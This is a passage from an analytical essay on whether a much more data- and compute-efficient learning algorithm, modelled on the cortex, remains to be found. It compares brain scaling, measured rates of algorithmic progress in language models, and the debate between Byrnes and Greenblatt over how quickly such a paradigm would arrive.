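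This is a strong argument that human intelligence did not require many inventions after the split, but it doesn't show how hard the shared design was to find. Vertebrate brains evolved for hundreds of millions of years before the human line began, and an engineer starting from nothing would have to reproduce that design as well.

One simple change is size. Dean, Corrado and Shlens (2012), in *Three Controversial Hypotheses Concerning Computation in the Primate Cortex*, ask whether a cortex that scales up well could explain the mental differences between people and their closest relatives. Cell counts are consistent with this and give no sign of a special human design. In 2009, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues reported that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, close to what they would expect of a primate brain of its size. About 16 billion are in the cortex, compared with an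 estimated 6 to 8 billion in a chimpanzee's.

However, a large number of cortical neurons isn't enough to produce science and farming. A 2014 study estimated that a long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice as many as a person. This doesn't prove that the whale's cortex is worse at learning, because whales have no hands and live in a very different environment.

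The comparison with chimpanzees can support either side of the argument about AI. If a primate brain gains the ability to do science by growing two or three times larger, developers might also get new abilities by enlarging their existing networks. Byrnes can answer that scaling worked in primates because their algorithm was already good, and that a worse algorithm might need far more growth to get the same result.

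Language models don't obviously scale in this way. With the constants Hoffmann and colleagues published, tripling a network from a third of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses to the full number would lower its predicted loss by only about 0.003, far too little to suggest a jump from chimpanzee to human abilities. Either the brain benefits much more from size than the formula predicts, or a small improvement in learning had large effects once people could talk to and teach each other. The second explanation is probably a big part of the truth, since people had brains of about the modern size for hundreds of thousands of years before they invented farming.

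### What a uniform cortex would imply

If the cortex does run one algorithm, that algorithm must be general, because it learns to see, move, speak and plan. It must also be fairly compact, since one description covers every region. It would be easier to find, because researchers could study the most accessible region without repeating the work for each of the 180 or so areas that neuroscientists distinguish in each half of the human cortex. A reliable estimate of one region's computation would also be a better guide to the rest.

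But a compact and general algorithm can be wasteful. The transformers behind today's language models are stacks of nearly identical layers, and one learning procedure trains all of them. The same basic design can learn to produce text, images, music or robot movements, and Byrnes himself uses it as an example of how one algorithm can learn many skills. Even if the cortex is also uniform and general, that is no reason to think it is better than a transformer.

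| Method | Why it counts as general and compact | Data it needs | Computation it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A transformer trained by gradient descent | One design and one learning procedure for many kinds of data | Trillions of tokens for a leading language model | About 10²⁵ FLOP or more for such a model |
| Solomonoff induction | One rule that covers every computable pattern | Little, unless the pattern is very complex | Infinite |
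| Natural selection | One process that produced every species | The lives of countless animals over hundreds of millions of years | Unknown, but enormous |
| The cortex, if it is uniform | One circuit plan for all the senses and skills | Perhaps 200 million tokens of language, plus the senses | 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP for the whole brain over 32 years, on Carlsmith's range |

The second column is much the same in every row, while the other two vary enormously. We therefore have to learn about the cortex's use of data and computation from comparisons that measure them directly, and knowing that the cortex is uniform adds almost nothing to those comparisons.

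The cortex's uniformity also shouldn't change our odds on whether its algorithm is familiar or undiscovered, since either kind would produce it. If O'Reilly is right that the cortex approximates backpropagation, we would expect the tissue to look alike everywhere, because backpropagation works the same way in every part of a network. His textbook, *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience*, adds that gradient-based learning can train probabilistic models as well as ordinary networks, so even evidence that the brain reasons with probabilities wouldn't point to a new kind of algorithm.

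A uniform cortex makes it less likely that the brain's advantage comes from thousands of separate inherited circuits. So if other evidence shows that people learn better than machines for reasons that priors, size and extra computation can't explain, uniformity would make it easier to find what machines are missing. The search might still take a long time, because nearly 50 years after Mountcastle's proposal, neuroscientists haven't agreed on what the common operation is, or whether there is one. Byrnes says researchers might work out the learning parts of the brain within five years, or might need a hundred.

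## What past algorithmic progress suggests about a large gain in both

Decades of research on learning algorithms can show how often a single change has sharply reduced both the data and the computation a learner needs. Language modelling has one good candidate, the move from LSTMs to transformers in 2017 and 2018, which probably reduced the need for computation much more than the need for data.

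### From LSTMs to transformers

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a text one token at a time. It stores what it has read in a fixed-length list of numbers, and learned switches called gates control which numbers it keeps or overwrites. For information about the first token to be available at the hundredth, it must survive every later update. A transformer instead keeps a separate record of every token in its window. A mechanism called attention compares the current position with all the earlier ones and draws mostly on the most relevant.

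In their 2020 paper on scaling laws, Kaplan and colleagues found that large transformers reached a lower loss than LSTMs with the same number of parameters. The LSTMs predicted the first tokens of a passage about as well, but stopped improving after roughly 100 tokens, while the transformers kept improving through the whole passage. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes cites the paper's chart of these results as evidence that a new kind of algorithm can have a different scaling curve. But the chart plots loss against parameters, so it doesn't show how much data or computation the transformers saved.

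In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small LSTMs and transformers, with up to 29 million parameters, and compared the FLOP each needed to reach the same loss. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer at a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much at a loss of 4.4. The researchers estimate a ratio of about 77 for the larger training runs typical of 2017, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The removable part of the transformer's loss fell as a power of computation, with an exponent of 0.093, and the two measured ratios imply an exponent of about 0.07 for the LSTM.

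If a developer reduces parameters (N) and training tokens (D) equally, a 77-fold reduction in compute (C = 6ND) reduces each by a factor of √77, or about nine. This assumes that both designs work best with the same number of tokens per parameter, which is uncertain for LSTMs. So the largest single improvement in this record probably reduced the data needed about ninefold at the scale used at the time. By comparison, leading models train on at least 28,000 times as much text as a person takes in.

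### Savings in only one resource

Many other famous improvements reduced the need for either data or computation and left the other unchanged or increased it. Hoffmann and colleagues' correction to earlier scaling advice, for example, saved computation but required more data. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. According to their published constants, a 16-billion-parameter model could reach the same loss with about a quarter of the computation, but it would need 1.3 trillion tokens, more than four times as much data.

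Mixture-of-experts networks also save computation. They divide their parameters into many blocks and use only a few blocks for each token, so most of the parameters require no computation for that token. DeepSeek-V3 uses this design, among other methods. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 2.8 million GPU hours, compared with 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for the largest Llama 3.1 model. Yet both models trained on about 15 trillion tokens.

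*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reviews similar measurements from other fields. In image recognition, the computation needed to match AlexNet, the leading system of 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019. The later systems trained on the same collection of images, so they used no less distinct data. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the experience needed to reach a given score halved every 5 to 18 months, depending on the task. Some of that progress, such as the 500-fold reduction in data from DQN to EfficientZero, left total computation roughly unchanged.

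Small gains in both data and compute efficiency exist, and Muon, a recent optimiser, is probably one. Its predecessor AdamW scales the change to each parameter separately. Muon works on a whole table of parameters at once and evens out the proposed change, so that a few strong directions don't dominate many weak ones. A commenter on one of Byrnes's posts says that Muon makes training about twice as efficient, but gives no source. If a network of the same size reaches the same loss in half the steps, it uses half the tokens and half the FLOP.

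About 15 improvements of that size would save a factor of 28,000 in data, but only if their effects multiplied. Gundlach and colleagues found that the effects of such improvements often don't multiply. When they combined all the changes they had tested, including the switch from LSTMs, the saving at small scale was 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold they would have predicted by multiplying the separate savings.

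### How fast the computation has fallen

Ho and colleagues estimated the combined effect of all these changes from the results of 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which each parameter and each token counts for more each year. They estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months. That is a nearly threefold reduction each year. If the reduction was split equally between parameters and data, the data needed halved every 16 months. At that rate, a 28,000-fold reduction in data would take about 20 years.

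At this rate, algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient over the whole period. But Gundlach and colleagues could explain only a 3,360-fold gain, and most of that came from two changes. Extrapolating to the scale of 2023, they estimated that the first transformers were 352 times more efficient than LSTMs, and that the correction by Hoffmann and colleagues multiplied efficiency by another 3.7. Everything else they counted multiplied it by a combined 2.6.

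A steady yearly rate of measured algorithmic progress can come from training larger models rather than from new algorithms. If developers adopted the transformer once, never improved it, and trained larger models each year, its advantage over an LSTM would keep growing, and a comparison with LSTMs would show rapid algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers improves by about 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, while its advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two.

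However, their explanation depends on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the claims about frontier models go at least five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Researchers have also spent much less effort tuning large LSTMs than large transformers, and better tuning might narrow the gap between them.

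More recent estimates are higher and even less certain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of ability and difficulty, so models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. It estimates that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of about 6 each year, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50.

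The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. It measures how much less training computation later developers need each year to match an earlier model's ability. For each of a dozen levels on a general index of ability, the study tracks the smallest amount of training computation any model had used to reach that level by each date. The median fall is 16-fold a year, and a weighted average is about 60-fold.

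That average depends heavily on one level, where six models released within seven months imply a fall of 30,000-fold a year. Without that level, the average drops to about 25-fold. Newer models may also score well because developers tuned them to the tests, or because they do more reasoning when they answer, which training computation doesn't include. Overall, MIRI expects a 20-fold fall over the next year, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 200.

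Matching an existing model's abilities is also easier than reaching them first. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the abilities of an earlier model, BERT, using 3 per cent of the training computation. But DistilBERT could not have existed without BERT, so counting only DistilBERT's training makes the method look far more efficient than it is.

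### Better data or better algorithms

Another part of this progress comes from better training text. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that data has been the main driver, and doubts that models have become much more sample-efficient in recent years. His evidence is that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Competitors can collect a model's answers through its public interface and train on them, but they can't copy the developer's training tricks that way. The short gap is suggestive, but training tricks also spread through published papers. DeepSeek, for example, has published many of its methods.

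Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the collections from OpenWebText, which contains web pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which uses a trained filter to select text likely to improve a model. They trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text, then compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests.

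With up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, the better text cut the computation needed by a factor of 12, and the better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Combining the newest text with the newest recipe saved less than the product of the two, which is about 44. Patel and Han's combined rate of 1.57-fold per year comes to about 15-fold over six years.

Better text can reduce both D and C in a training run, but it leaves the learner unchanged, and the developer has to collect far more text than the model reads. Patel and Han also warn that careful filtering may help small models more than large ones. Many changes to the recipes were meant to keep very large training runs stable, a benefit that wouldn't show up in small experiments.

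*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from published work. Byrnes thinks the transformer mattered a great deal, but estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have added less than a tenfold gain, or about 30 per cent a year. His earlier estimate was a three- to fivefold gain, which he raised after readers listed improvements he had left out. He says he is not an expert on training language models.

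Byrnes checks his view against nanochat, a small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that the reduction could combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 2.5 from running the hardware more efficiently, and 5 from better learning algorithms. This division is his guess, and others would fit the known total equally well.

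The table shows how long it would take to reduce computation a thousandfold at each of these rates.

| Estimate | Fall in computation per year | Time for a thousandfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, recipes only | 1.24 times | 32 years |
| Byrnes, core algorithm since 2018 | 1.3 times | 26 years |
| Patel and Han, recipes and text | 1.57 times | 15 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8 times | 6.6 years |
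| Ho and colleagues, 2025 estimate | 6 times | 3.9 years |
| MIRI, median for catching up | 16 times | 2.5 years |
| MIRI, weighted average for catching up | 60 times | 1.7 years |

The slow rates at the top are the most relevant to whether a much better learning algorithm remains to be found, because they exclude most of the effects of better data, distillation and growing scale.

### Would somebody have found it already?

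One objection is that if a far better kind of algorithm existed, the enormous rewards for finding it should have led somebody to it by now. Byrnes associates this objection with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. In 2018, Christiano argued that machine learning quickly gets close to the best attainable results once the hardware and data are available. He thought it plausible that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given 2017's computers, software tools and data, could nearly match the best 2017 systems within three years.

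In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear many years after they become possible, but he lists inventions that did come late, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. He also argues that a problem can be hard even if its solution is short. Mathematicians have not proved the Riemann hypothesis despite a million-dollar prize, and many proofs look simple once someone has found them. Researchers were confused about cause and effect in statistics for decades before Judea Pearl and others developed a simple framework.

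The causal inference example is the best of these, because many capable people had worked on the problem and the answer turned out to be compact. Few people were looking for a better suitcase, and nobody knows whether the Riemann hypothesis has a short proof. Byrnes relies mostly on his argument from the cortex.

The strength of the objection depends on how thoroughly researchers have searched. Suppose someone starts out 50 per cent confident that such an algorithm exists. If researchers would have had an even chance of finding it by now if it existed, their failure lowers that confidence to 33 per cent. If they would have had a 90 per cent chance, the confidence falls to 9 per cent.

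Byrnes's belief that the algorithm needs little computation makes researchers' failure to find it more surprising. If it worked only on a giant cluster, they could easily have missed it, since few of them have one. But thousands of researchers have had access to a gaming GPU or better, and Byrnes says people have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand the cortex. So he has to believe that the idea is very hard to find but needs very little further work once found.

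### Why a large cluster might come first

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that even if a much better paradigm exists, somebody will have a worse version of it before anyone has the complete, efficient one. AI companies own enormous clusters and can make up for an inefficient algorithm with more computation. He therefore expects that, more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, someone will use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. Governments that monitor large clusters would then have some warning.

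He expects the slow part to be getting from a system that needs perhaps 1,000 times the brain's computation to one that needs about the same amount. At the rates in the table, that would take between 1.7 and 32 years. A new field might move faster because it would have more easy improvements left to find. But Greenblatt doesn't think a simple core idea guarantees quick development. He says a 30-page guide could explain much of how modern language models work, but reaching that point took many years of research.

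Byrnes answers that a partial version would not be impressive enough for anyone to scale up. He argues that a version missing some essential part of the brain's design will do nothing that language models can't already do, and that once a version can do more, only a little work will remain. He also doubts that companies could benefit early by adding pieces of the new method to language models, because he thinks the cortex is the important missing piece and AI researchers already use the brain's other tricks wherever they help.

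Another commenter argued that evolution could only have built the brain through steps that were each useful, so engineers should find useful intermediate versions too. Someone replied that the problem was like taking apart a finished steam engine and copying it piece by piece. The copy might not run until the last piece is in place, even though cruder engines once worked.

The two also disagree about what the game of Go suggests. Byrnes compares language models to older Go programs, and the new paradigm to AlphaGo and its successors, which learned far better. Greenblatt replies that Go programs took years to pass through the range of human ability. He estimates that going from a skilled human's level to far beyond the best human would take 30 to 300 times more computation. On this analogy, he says, language models would already be doing much of people's work by the time the new paradigm,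 running on vast computers, overtook them.

The history of language models fits Greenblatt's account better than Byrnes's. Transformers were useful long before they were efficient. Companies scaled them up while they were still wasteful, and the cost of matching GPT-2 fell 600-fold only over the following seven years. Byrnes's account requires the new paradigm to be close to all-or-nothing, which is possible but was not true of the transformer.

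### One transition is a small sample

This record covers improvements to neural networks that researchers already knew how to train. We can reasonably expect further work of that kind to keep bringing many small gains and, occasionally, a larger one. The record gives little support to the view that ordinary improvements will make models as data-efficient as people within a few years.

The record is much weaker evidence about an algorithm unlike any that researchers have tried. It contains one very large change to the learner in the 11 years from 2012 to 2023. If such changes come at random, one event in 11 years is consistent with anything from one every two years to less than one every 400 years. We can also infer almost nothing from it about how large the next one could be. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the importance of scale in past gains as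 weak evidence against using past algorithmic progress to predict future progress at all.

Byrnes draws a different lesson from the same history. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he argues that if language models improved by less than a factor of ten after their main idea was in place, a new paradigm might also come close to its best performance soon after its discovery. He admits this is not very strong evidence. The argument also covers only what happens after a discovery, and gives us no reason to expect one.

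Researchers could recognise a large gain in both data and compute efficiency early by running small experiments at several scales and checking whether the new algorithm's loss falls faster with distinct data and with total computation. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer's curve was already visibly steeper than the LSTM's below 10¹⁷ FLOP, which an RTX 4090 can perform in about 20 minutes at the speed Byrnes gives.
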